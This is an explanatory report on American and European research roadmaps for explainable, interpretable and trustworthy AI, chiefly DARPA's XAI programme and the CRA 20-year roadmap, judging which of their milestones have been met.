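# Research roadmaps for explainable, interpretable and trustworthy AI: short-, five- and ten-year goals and how far they have been met

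## What explanation, interpretability and trust mean in a research roadmap

A research roadmap is a published plan that sets research goals and gives exact or approximate dates by which researchers should reach them. A goal's horizon is the time allowed for reaching it, often five or ten years, and a milestone is a dated result on the way to a more distant goal. Since 2015, government agencies and scientific societies in the United States and Europe have drawn up roadmaps for making artificial intelligence that people can understand and have good reason to rely on.

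The need for explanation comes from machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and often nobody can read them from the finished model. A neural network, the most successful type of model, passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units and can have billions of parameters. Such a model is commonly called a black box because it may predict tornadoes well and still leave the forecaster with no idea why it predicts one tonight.

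### Definitions that disagree

The most usable definitions of interpretability and explanation come from *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, a 2019 plan from the Computing Research Association, whose members are mostly North American computing departments and laboratories. A model is interpretable when someone who looks inside it can readily predict what output a given input will produce, and how changing the input would change the output. An explanation is any presentation, such as an argument, a series of inference steps or a picture, that lets a person make the same predictions. It may concern one output or the system's general behaviour, for example that a face-recognition system always ignores hair. Both definitions can be tested by showing someone the model or the explanation, changing the input, and checking whether they correctly predict the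 output.

Other bodies define the same words differently. McGovern, Bostrom and colleagues (2022), in *NSF AI Institute for Research on Trustworthy AI*, describe a research institute that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds for weather and ocean applications. They call a method explainable if people can make sense of it post hoc, meaning after training, and interpretable if its designers made it understandable from the start. They do not count any neural network as interpretable.

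NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes explainability from interpretability differently. Explainability concerns the mechanism, or how a system reached a decision, while interpretability concerns the output, or why the system reached that decision, including what it means to the user. An earlier draft (NIST, 2021) tied explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether its output helps them make a meaningful decision. The wording may change again because NIST is revising the framework.

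The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses mainly on explainability, which its 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Timing matters because a pilot may have only seconds to use an explanation, while an accident investigator may have months. EASA therefore separates the detailed view of the inner workings that engineers, certifiers and investigators need from the information a flight crew can use.

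These differences change what counts as success. A weather office might run a large neural network and attach to each warning a plain sentence on what it means for the roads. The system could be interpretable by NIST's definition but not by McGovern and colleagues', however good the sentence. CRA's definition would require the forecaster to say what the network would predict if the wind dropped. *Artificial Intelligence for Earth System Predictability (AI4ESP)*, Argonne National Laboratory's 2022 report of a US Department of Energy workshop, sets the goal that most AI methods should be either explainable or interpretable within ten years. That goal is modest if an understandable post hoc analysis is enough, but very demanding if users have to pass a prediction test. The report's chapter on the subject acknowledges that there are many published definitions and that some conflict.

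From here on, this report uses "interpretable" in CRA's sense, because a person can check whether a system meets it. Explainable AI (XAI) is the broader term for methods that give people reasons for a system's outputs, including outputs of models too complex to inspect.

### What "trustworthy" adds

Explanation is only one part of trustworthy AI. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system: it gives valid results reliably; it is safe; it resists attack and recovers from disruption; someone is accountable for it, and information about it is available; people can explain and interpret what it does; it protects privacy; and it treats people fairly, with harmful bias managed. Validity and reliability are the foundation, since a system that gives wrong answers is of little use even if it is well explained. The characteristics can conflict. An organisation may have to give up some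 predictive accuracy to get a model that people can interpret, and NIST offers no formula for that choice, which depends on the values at stake in each setting.

EASA divides the subject into four "building blocks": analysis of the application's safety, security and ethics; assurance of the learning process; human factors; and safety risk mitigation. It includes the last because engineers may not always be able to work out how a model reaches its results, and the remaining risk then has to be managed. CRA starts from reasons for distrust, including unrepresentative training data, a badly formulated problem, deliberate attack and complexity. One of its remedies combines explanation with uncertainty quantification, which gives each prediction a justified range or probability. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about seventy of them.

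Definitions of trustworthiness differ over whether it lies in the user's perception or in the system. McGovern and colleagues treat it as a user's judgement of whether, when and how far to trust something, which depends on that user's values and experience. They warn against confusing it with compliance with a formal standard. NIST also calls trustworthiness a social concept, but an auditor could look for most of its seven characteristics in a system. Auditors test the system, whereas researchers who study perception have to interview or observe its users. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because a persuasive display can raise confidence in a poor forecast, and people may not use a thoroughly tested system.

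Appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong, connects the two. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, a user who always follows it makes 20 mistakes. If an explanation helps that user reject 15 of the 20 bad answers and none of the good ones, the user trusts the system less but makes only 5 mistakes. Researchers who only surveyed users about how much they trust the system would conclude that the explanation had failed. *Trust and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, by Bostrom, Demuth and colleagues, argues that trust varies with context and over time, so any effort to "calibrate" it needs close empirical scrutiny.

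### The main families of method

Some models, such as a short decision tree or a weighted sum, are simple enough to inspect. If a flood model adds three centimetres of river level for each millimetre of rain, anyone can work out the effect of ten millimetres more. But a tree with ten thousand branches is as hard to inspect as a neural network, and the weights in a weighted sum of a million pixels mean nothing to anyone. Scientists can also build models whose internal quantities have physical meaning, or use an algorithm to recover a physical law directly from data. Argonne National Laboratory notes that demonstrations of law discovery had so far worked only on systems with little noise and few variables, unlike the Earth.

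Every other family of methods works post hoc, on a trained model. Feature attribution scores each input for its contribution to one output. For images, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced the output. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit back from the output through the network, layer by layer. A third approach compares the model's output with and without each input, and divides the credit using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a coalition's winnings among its members.

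Shapley's rule splits a change in a model's output between its inputs. For example, a model outputs 10 with neither of two inputs, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both, so the inputs together raise the output by 50. The amount each input adds depends on which comes first, so the rule averages that amount over both orders.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
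| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A gets 30 and B gets 20, which together make up the full 50. With *n* inputs, the credit to input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only that group is present. The bracket is what *i* adds to the group, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before *i*. Two inputs require four outputs from the model. Twenty inputs require more than a million, so in practice analysts approximate, commonly with a method named SHAP. Argonne National Laboratory reports that such approximations have turned out qualitatively wrong in some important uses.

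Even the exact calculation has limits. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the analyst substitutes a value, such as the average, and the choice of substitute can change the scores. The scores also don't show how the inputs interact. In the example, A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, so the remaining 20 appears only when both are present, and the rule splits it evenly. A different model, with outputs of 10, 40, 30 and 60, has no interaction but yields the same credits of 30 and 20. Someone who saw only the credits would guess that removing B from the original model leaves 60 − 20 = 40, when it actually leaves 30. The attribution therefore fails CRA's test of an explanation, even though it divides the credit correctly.

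Local approximations replace the complex model with a simple one that holds only near a single case. The best-known method is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). The analyst makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. Such a formula can be accurate near the case and wrong farther away, just as the straight line 6*x* − 9 closely matches the curve *x*² only near *x* = 3. At 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at 6 the line gives 27 and the curve 36. Argonne's chapter groups partial dependence plots with these methods; they show how the output changes on average as one or two inputs vary. The chapter also objects that analysts use LIME and related methods to fit the data and not the model they are meant to explain, in which case the approximation may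 miss what the model has learned.

A counterfactual is a changed input that would have produced a different output. Counterfactuals suit the way people ask for reasons. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, summarised in Argonne's chapter, found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another and do not expect the complete cause. Ates and colleagues built a counterfactual method that finds which of several time series would have to change, and how, for a classifier to give the desired output. Explanation by example compares a case with familiar ones. A vision model trained on rifles but not handguns can flag a handgun as new and still classify it as a weapon. Both forms are easy to understand but partial, because many different changes might have produced a different output and the user sees only one.

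Mechanistic interpretability, the last family, is the study of which parts inside a network cause which behaviour. Researchers record the activity of the network's units as it processes different inputs and form a hypothesis about what some group of units represents. They then switch off or alter that group and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This step is important because a unit can be active during a behaviour without causing it. Argonne's 2022 chapter has one sentence on this work.

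None of these procedures guarantees that people will understand more or decide better. Only a user study, an experiment with the people concerned, can establish whether they do.

### Who writes the plans, and what binds anyone to them

How binding a goal is depends on who set it. In a funded programme, an agency such as DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, writes the goals, chooses teams by competition and pays them in phases, with evaluations along the way. The agreements require the teams to do the work and submit to evaluation, and the agency can stop paying them, but no agreement can guarantee that a hard problem has a solution.

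A workshop report is not binding. E3SM's *AI4ESP Report* (2022), an announcement from the Energy Department's Earth-modelling project, says that over 740 participants from 178 institutions took part in the workshop, held from October to December 2021, and presents the resulting report as the view of the science community. Eight researchers from national laboratories and universities wrote the report's chapter on explainable and trustworthy AI. The department sponsored the report, but a disclaimer at the front states that the views in it are not necessarily those of the government. CRA's roadmap is similar, in that researchers are telling funders what they think is worth funding.

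Government bodies write national strategies, which work mainly through budgets. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the US National Science and Technology Council issued a research plan in 2019 that called for trustworthy AI without defining "trustworthy". The NSF then made trustworthy AI one of six priority themes in a call for new research institutes, and the weather institute of McGovern and colleagues won funding under it. Part of that institute's work is to define "trustworthy".

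A regulator's plan can end in law. EASA published a roadmap in May 2023, a concept paper in March 2024 and a formal proposal for detailed specifications in November 2025, which it presents as its response to the European Union's AI Act (EASA, 2026). EASA states that the 2024 concept paper is not yet definitive guidance, although the agency may already refer to it in individual certification projects. In June 2026 it released for comment the final concept paper foreseen in its roadmap (EASA, 2026). Such a plan affects applicants more than researchers. It doesn't require anyone to invent an explainable landing system, but a company that wants approval for one will have to produce the evidence required by the rules.

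### When a goal counts as met

A goal is met when the stated result exists in the stated setting. It is partly met when the result exists only in a narrower setting, or when only some of the stated parts exist. It is not met when the result is absent. Some goals are impossible to judge because they were stated without a test.

CRA set a ten-year milestone that interpretable or explainable models become a requirement for all high-risk applications. Anyone can check this against laws and regulations, and the word "all" makes it hard to meet in full. CRA's fifteen-year milestone is algorithms that "explain their actions effectively", but it does not specify how effective the explanations must be. Argonne National Laboratory's report combines specific and vague goals for the same year. By year five, it calls for a publicly accepted definition of trustworthy AI for the environmental sciences,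 which either exists or does not, and for "a continued focus" on developing explainable methods, which almost any activity would satisfy.

Many of the goals are due after December 2026, such as the Energy Department workshop's ten-year goals, which are due in 2032. For these, "not met" means still open, so the verdict should appear with the due date. "Met" does not mean that the roadmap caused the result, since people who never read a roadmap can still achieve its goals.

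## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2015 to 2021

DARPA began planning its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015. Neural networks had improved rapidly over the previous few years, but they were black boxes. Earlier AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a record of those steps, though users often found it a poor explanation. DARPA spent a year surveying researchers, comparing strategies and choosing goals, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by people who managed and evaluated the programme.

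DARPA invited proposals in August 2016. Its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) set the goal of creating a set of machine-learning techniques that would enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. These users were people who have to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations deserve more work, or an operator who tests a new autonomous system and decides how to use it on later missions. They would need to understand individual decisions, know the system's strengths and weaknesses, and anticipate what it would do in new situations. DARPA also hoped that they could correct the system's mistakes, but warned that this was beyond most techniques of the time.

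David Gunning, the first programme manager, briefed prospective bidders the day after the call came out. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) expected 8 to 12 technical teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. Eleven teams at those rates would cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

Eleven teams from universities and companies started work in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

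### The assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability

DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between a model's accuracy and its explainability. Gunning's slides showed this trade-off in a graph, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. The positions were illustrative, and the slides labelled the explainability axis "notional".

If the tension is real, the best technique depends on the job. An analyst with a million photographs to sort may need the most accurate classifier and accept a rough explanation of its choices. An operator who has to answer for every decision may prefer a weaker model that they can follow. DARPA therefore paid for a range of techniques, so that later developers could choose among them, and described three strategies for producing them:

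- **Deep explanation** modifies a neural network so that it yields reasons as well as answers. The Raytheon BBN team matched units inside an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, and its system could then support the answer "bicycle" by listing the parts it had detected.
- **Interpretable models** replace the network with something a person can follow. DARPA's examples included Bayesian rule lists, which are short series of if–then rules that an algorithm learns from data.
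- **Model induction** runs experiments on a finished model and fits a simpler one to its behaviour. DARPA's example was LIME, the local approximation method. The Charles River Analytics team added and removed whole concepts and built a causal model of how each affected the output.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known criticism of the trade-off in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She objected that the axes of DARPA's graph measured nothing, and argued that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones on structured data with meaningful variables, such as criminal or medical records. DARPA's own call cites her work with Letham and colleagues on Bayesian rule lists as a promising direction. If she is right, a hospital may be able to predict strokes from patient records using a model its doctors can read, without losing any accuracy.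 Her argument is weaker for raw images and video, which many of DARPA's teams worked on, because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

DARPA met its goal of creating a suite of techniques, but it never replaced the notional graph with a measured one. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by Turek, Gunning's successor as programme manager, shows the new techniques in better positions on the same kind of graph, still labelled "notional". Developers can pick from the portfolio but can't look up how much accuracy they would lose with each choice.

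### What DARPA scheduled and what it got

The plan had an 18-month phase for demonstrations and a 30-month phase for comparative evaluations. Most milestones had a due month, so they are easy to check.

| Milestone in the 2016 call | Due | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate systems on problems the teams chose | By month 16 | First formal evaluation in autumn 2018 | Met |
| Summarise psychological theories of explanation | Month 12 | Literature review, with a public version in 2019 | Met |
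| Deliver a computational model of explanation | Month 24 | Descriptive models only | Not met |
| Show that the model predicts how well explanations work | Yearly in phase two | No computational model to test | Not met |
| Evaluate systems on common problems | Yearly in phase two | Two evaluations, across a variety of problems | Partly met |
| Deliver software libraries and toolkits | End of phase two | Public open-source toolkit | Met |

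The common problems would have allowed comparison between teams. The evaluator was to give several teams the same task, measure how well users did with each system, and run existing machine-learning techniques as a baseline. DARPA explicitly wanted to avoid a tailor-made problem for each project. But according to Gunning and colleagues, it soon became clear that trying many approaches across many domains would be more valuable. That was a reasonable choice for a young field, and it produced work on driving, medical images, strategy games and video. However, nobody can rank a driving explanation against a radiology explanation when the tasks, users and measures all differ, so the programme ended without evidence on which of its strategies works best.

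The more ambitious computational model would have been software that used psychological theory to predict how effective an explanation would be. The psychology team was to test the model's predictions against the results of the other teams' experiments. A reliable model would have let developers quickly compare many versions of an explanation and recruit people to test only the best ones. The managers concluded that the model had been "a bridge too far".

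The psychology team did produce a descriptive model, essentially a diagram of how explanation affects a user. The user receives an explanation and revises their mental model, or idea of how the system works. A better mental model should improve their performance and help them judge when to rely on the system. Researchers can use the diagram to see what to measure at each step, but not to predict the result. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a publication list by team member Clancey, also includes recommendations for assessing systems in which people and AI work together.

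DARPA had started to retreat on both points by 2019. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published that year, the label for the second phase changed from "comparative evaluations", used in 2016, to "government evaluations". The psychology team's task became a "theoretical" model, though DARPA had first asked for a computational one.

### How the evaluators scored the studies

DARPA knew in 2016 that measuring an explanation's effectiveness was a research problem in itself. It planned for automated tests that developers could run at any time, online experiments perhaps once a month, and intensive experiments with people once a year. By 2019, Gunning and Aha accepted that an automatic measure would be convenient, but that only experiments with people could settle whether an explanation helped them.

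Their evaluation framework has five measures of an explanation. Researchers can check it against criteria for a good explanation, ask users how satisfied they are, test whether users can predict the system's behaviour, measure how well users perform their task, and test whether users know when to rely on the system. A team would compare four conditions:

1. the new system with its explanations turned off
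2. the same system with full explanations
3. the same system with partial explanations
4. a state-of-the-art system that offers no explanations

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing the second and fourth shows whether the model and its explanations together are better than what a user could have had anyway, which matters if a team has given up accuracy to make its model explainable. The partial condition helps identify which part of an explanation is useful.

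For the final year, a group led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory developed an "explanation scoring system" to rate the design of user studies. Assessors rated each study's task, domain, explanations, interface, users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A well-designed study could score highly even if it found that the explanation was useless.

Scoring study design was a sensible response to the loss of common problems, because an evaluator can check that each experiment is sound even when eleven teams run different ones. Gunning and colleagues found that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with experimental psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. But developers can't use a score for study design to judge whether one explanation is better than another, and the programme's managers acknowledged that the field still needed established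 measures that developers could easily apply. DARPA therefore only partly met its goal of an evaluation framework.

### Whether users understood the systems

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked alone, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

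Turek's main lessons from these studies are mixed. Users preferred systems that gave explanations over those that gave only decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help. They were most useful when the AI was wrong, but the mental effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse. These last two lessons create a practical problem because users don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they have to spend effort on every explanation to benefit from a few.

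Oregon State University ran one of the most informative series of studies, summarised in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues). In the first study, 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, a third saw bars showing the kinds of reward the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it or any explanation of it. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent worked.

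Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions of the agent than the group with none. Predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next in every group, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice. The group with both kinds of explanation would have done poorly on CRA's prediction test, despite its better descriptions.

The researchers suspected that the agent itself was part of the problem. It had learned which actions tended to work well but had no model of how the game would unfold, so it had no plan for users to understand. They built a new agent that looked ahead through possible moves and showed users its search tree, and compared it with a version without look-ahead, with 11 students in each group. The students who saw the search tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared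 with 20 in the other group. That suggests they used the explanations more, although the count includes remarks that an explanation was confusing and doesn't measure whether the students were right.

A study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare had a more encouraging result. Its system explained why an algorithm had or had not detected a collapsed lung in a chest image by showing the radiologist similar images. The researchers chose these using Bayesian teaching, a method that selects the examples most likely to lead a learner to the right conclusion. Turek reports that radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, including where it went wrong, but this result does not show whether their diagnoses would improve.

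DARPA's goal of user understanding was partly met. Some explanations helped some people understand a particular system, but Gunning and colleagues concluded that no universal solution exists, because different users need different explanations. A doctor, for instance, explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They judged that software able to adapt to its audience in this way was well beyond the state of the art.

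### Whether users trusted the systems appropriately

The managers singled out a result on trust from the University of California, Berkeley. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, built a driving model that turns camera images into a sentence, such as "the road is wet", turns the sentence into a command, such as "slow down", and drives accordingly. People can read these sentences as an explanation of the car's behaviour, and can also supply their own, which the car will act on.

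In a simulator, the car failed to stop at a red light in heavy rain and at a stop marking on the road. It failed less often when the researchers advised it that "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Twenty people then rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. Ten saw only the car's behaviour. The other ten saw the car with its explanations, and then saw it before and after it received advice, according to Kim and colleagues' supplement. Explanations raised trust slightly and advice raised it much more.

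Turek generalises from this that the ability to take advice improves trust "significantly beyond explanations alone", but the experiment is too small to support that claim. Only ten people saw the advice, they were the same ten who had just rated the explanations, and Kim and colleagues report no statistical test. The car also drove better with advice, so the judges may have trusted it more just because it stopped when it should.

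The larger problem is that DARPA asked for appropriate trust, but the Berkeley team measured only the amount of trust, not whether it rose for good decisions and fell for bad ones. Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong is better evidence, since appropriate trust depends largely on catching errors. This is enough to call the goal partly met, but only for the tasks the teams tested.

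### Whether users could manage and correct the systems

Oregon State's final study most closely resembled the job of DARPA's test operator, who has to find out where a system is unreliable. By then the researchers believed that their participants were struggling to invent a method for studying the agent while trying to understand it. So they adapted the US Army's after-action review, used since the 1970s to discuss what was supposed to happen in an exercise, what did happen and why. In the AI version, users write down what they think the agent should do, watch what it does, study the explanation, say why it acted that way and suggest improvements.

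The researchers asked experienced strategy game players with no background in AI to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only one group followed the review process. That group reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, compared with 6.3 in the other group. Its members also found more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports was correct, so they weren't simply guessing more often.

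This is strong evidence for the review process but weaker evidence about the explanations, because no group followed the process without them. Dodge and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat explanation as a form of teaching and plan what the user does with it.

Carnegie Mellon University tested a different management task, detecting sabotage. An attacker can "poison" an image classifier during training so that it makes a chosen mistake whenever a hidden trigger, such as a patch of colour, appears in an image. The university's tool creates altered images that give clues to the trigger, and the user then tests the likely candidates. According to Turek, a person using this tool did better than the automated detectors available in September 2020.

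These studies show that explanations can help people supervise AI, at least when they have a good procedure or tool. The settings were much narrower than the military operations DARPA had in mind, so this goal was also only partly met.

Correcting mistakes was an optional goal, listed as "extra credit" in DARPA's slides. The teams made some progress towards it, as the Berkeley car shows. A passenger's advice could correct a particular decision, but telling the car that a light is red would not fix an inability to see red lights in the rain. Kim and colleagues also trained the car on general rules linking what a driver sees to what they should do. This is closer to a lasting correction, but the rules have to be ready before training.

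### Whether explanation improves accuracy

Gunning and colleagues say the programme found evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, which counts against a simple trade-off between the two. They reason that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what matters in the data. For example, a network trained only to brake might associate braking with almost anything in the picture. Training it to produce the words "the light is red" as well encourages it to use the light.

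The Berkeley driving model fits this account. Kim and colleagues measured how far its predicted path deviated from a human driver's over the next three seconds. Adding the part trained on people's explanations reduced the median error from 1.35 to 0.81 metres when the model received the car's speed as an input, but only from 2.28 to 2.14 metres when it did not.

Turek's example is Guided Zoom, which checks whether an image classifier is relying on the right evidence. It uses an explanation method to find the regions behind each likely answer, compares them with the evidence for that answer in the training data, and can then change the classifier's decision. It is most useful for telling apart very similar things.

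| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% correct | 85.0% correct | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% correct | 88.3% correct | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% correct | 88.9% correct | 11% |

The managers' claim therefore holds in a modest form, that methods developed for explanation can make a neural network more accurate. It is less clear whether explanation itself caused the improvement. The driving model was trained on thousands of human comments that simpler models did not have, and extra information of any kind might have helped. Guided Zoom uses an explanation as an internal check, and would improve accuracy even if no person ever looked at the explanation.

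These results also don't overturn DARPA's original trade-off, which concerned the choice between neural networks and simpler models. Both examples are neural networks, and a user still can't work out their answers by inspecting them. Rudin's comparison of simple and complex models on the same data challenges DARPA's original graph more directly. Gunning and colleagues caution that the benefit may not appear in every case and that researchers still need to find out when it does.

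### Who has used the toolkit

The programme's longest-lasting product is the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), a public collection of its code, papers and lessons. Kitware, a software company whose researchers were on the Berkeley team, develops the toolkit. Its xaitk-saliency component, which produces saliency maps for image classifiers and object detectors, has the clearest record of later use.

Interest came mainly from people who test AI for the US military. A notice in the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) shows that the Pentagon's operational testing office was following the programme a year after it ended. Kitware also talked to the Joint AI Center, then the Pentagon's AI office, about using xaitk-saliency to add explanations to the center's testing. The center's successor added the toolkit to JATIC, its collection of software for testing AI models. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* reports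 a further one-year, $2.2 million award to maintain XAITK and a companion toolkit for testing robustness, move them into more operational settings and increase their use across the department.

Testers use saliency maps differently from the analysts in DARPA's call. If a detector misses a vehicle in fog, a tester can spend an hour checking whether the vehicle influenced the detector's output. The XAITK documentation favours methods that work without access to a model's internals, because testers often lack that access. DARPA had testers in mind in 2016, so the toolkit's use in testing is a success. The toolkit has no known use among intelligence analysts, who need something different because they have to decide quickly whether to believe one recommendation among hundreds.

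## The 20-year roadmap of American AI researchers, 2019

In autumn 2018, while DARPA was running the first formal evaluation of its explanation systems, American AI researchers began drafting a much longer-term plan that had no budget of its own. The Computing Community Consortium, the part of CRA that promotes new directions in computing research, asked the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) to lead the work. AAAI is a scientific society with more than 4,000 members. Its president, Yolanda Gil, and president-elect, Bart Selman, organised three workshops.

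The first workshop, in November 2018, discussed how to combine separate AI abilities in one system. Two more followed in January 2019, one on interaction between AI systems and people, and one on "self-aware learning", meaning machine learning that can recognise its own limits. The three workshops involved 91 researchers from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. For each topic they set "stretch goals" for 2040 and milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years. Ten days after the last workshop, more than 500 people attended a town hall meeting on a preliminary version of the roadmap. The Computing Community Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2019) dates the full public draft to 13 May 2019 and the final version to 6 August.

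The researchers also asked for federal funding throughout the 20 years, including for national research centres that would each support about 100 faculty members and 500 students. They made their forecasts conditional on research being "properly supported", so a milestone could be missed because of insufficient funding or because the problem was hard.

### The milestones

The workshop on self-aware learning produced the main goals for explanation, along with goals for uncertainty and data provenance. Data provenance is the record of how people selected, measured and labelled the data. Several of the uncertainty goals concern data shift, which happens when the data a model is used on differ from its training data. For example, a model trained on patients at a university hospital might be used in a hospital for veterans.

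| Due | Explanation | Uncertainty | Data provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Algorithms learn high-performing, interpretable models from data with meaningful features | Good theory of the sources of error; uncertainty estimates for basic data shift | Standards in at least two disciplines |
| 2029 | All high-risk applications must use interpretable or explainable models | Algorithms detect most flawed data; estimates for all forms of data shift | Most scientific and engineering fields adopt standards |
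| 2034 | Algorithms explain their actions effectively | Algorithms detect and adapt to many wrongly formulated models | All leading machine-learning toolkits support the standards |
| 2040 | Every system explains its beliefs and its reasoning about specific cases | Every system maintains a model of its own competence | Virtually all commercial systems use provenance information |

The explanation goals come in an odd order, with regulators requiring explanations by 2029 but researchers making them effective only by 2034. For five years, a company could therefore have to explain its system without a reliable method for doing so. It could instead comply by using an interpretable model, since the 2029 milestone is worded "interpretable and/or explainable". This makes the 2024 milestone more important, because the 2029 requirement is reasonable only if interpretable models are good enough to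 use.

### Interpretable models by 2024

Data with meaningful features usually means a table whose columns a person can understand, such as age, income or blood pressure. The condition excludes raw images and sound, where Rudin's case for simple models is weakest. One of the strongest interpretable methods for tables is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which came out of Microsoft Research. As *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, an EBM's prediction is a sum of separate contributions from the columns:

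$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here β₀ is a starting value and *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve that gives the contribution of column *j* at each of its values. The last sum covers a few pairs of columns whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The training algorithm builds the curves gradually from small decision trees, one column at a time, and then adds the pairs that best reduce the remaining error. For a yes-or-no question, the model converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−score</sup>).

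Suppose a heart-disease model starts at −4.0, adds 1.2 for a patient aged 70 and 0.5 for smoking. The score is −2.3, a probability of about 9 per cent. Without smoking, the score would be −2.8, or about 6 per cent. Anyone with the curves can work this out, so the model passes CRA's prediction test. The pair terms also show interactions that Shapley credits do not. In the earlier example with outputs of 10, 30, 20 and 60, an EBM could list 20 for A, 10 for B and another 20 for the pair.

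On some real problems, this transparency sacrifices almost no accuracy. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 American survey respondents had ever had a heart attack. They measured the chance that a model scores a random person who has had a heart attack higher than a random person who has not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The EBM reached 0.8430 and the best opaque model 0.8440. The EBM also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took 19 minutes.

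However, logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, reached 0.8405 on the same data. The survey evidently contained few complex patterns for a model to find, so the near-tie doesn't show that EBMs perform as well when such patterns matter.

*TabArena* (2025), a continuing benchmark of 51 datasets, offers a broader comparison. It rates models with the Elo system used in chess, in which a model gains points by beating others on a dataset. A standard random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees, is fixed at 1,000. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the full standings as of October 2026. The table below shows five of the 99 entries. The last column shows the percentage by which the best model on each dataset had a lower error than the listed model, averaged across datasets.

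| Model | Can a person inspect it? | Elo, all datasets | Elo, classification | Elo, regression | Best model's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |
| EBM | Yes | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | No | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| LimiX-2 | No | 1,948 | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3.3% |
| Kumo-Tabular | No | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |

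LightGBM combines many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. For years this was the standard way to make accurate predictions from a table. The last two entries are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train in advance on a wide variety of tables, many of them artificial. The network takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without further training. It doesn't produce human-readable rules for that table.

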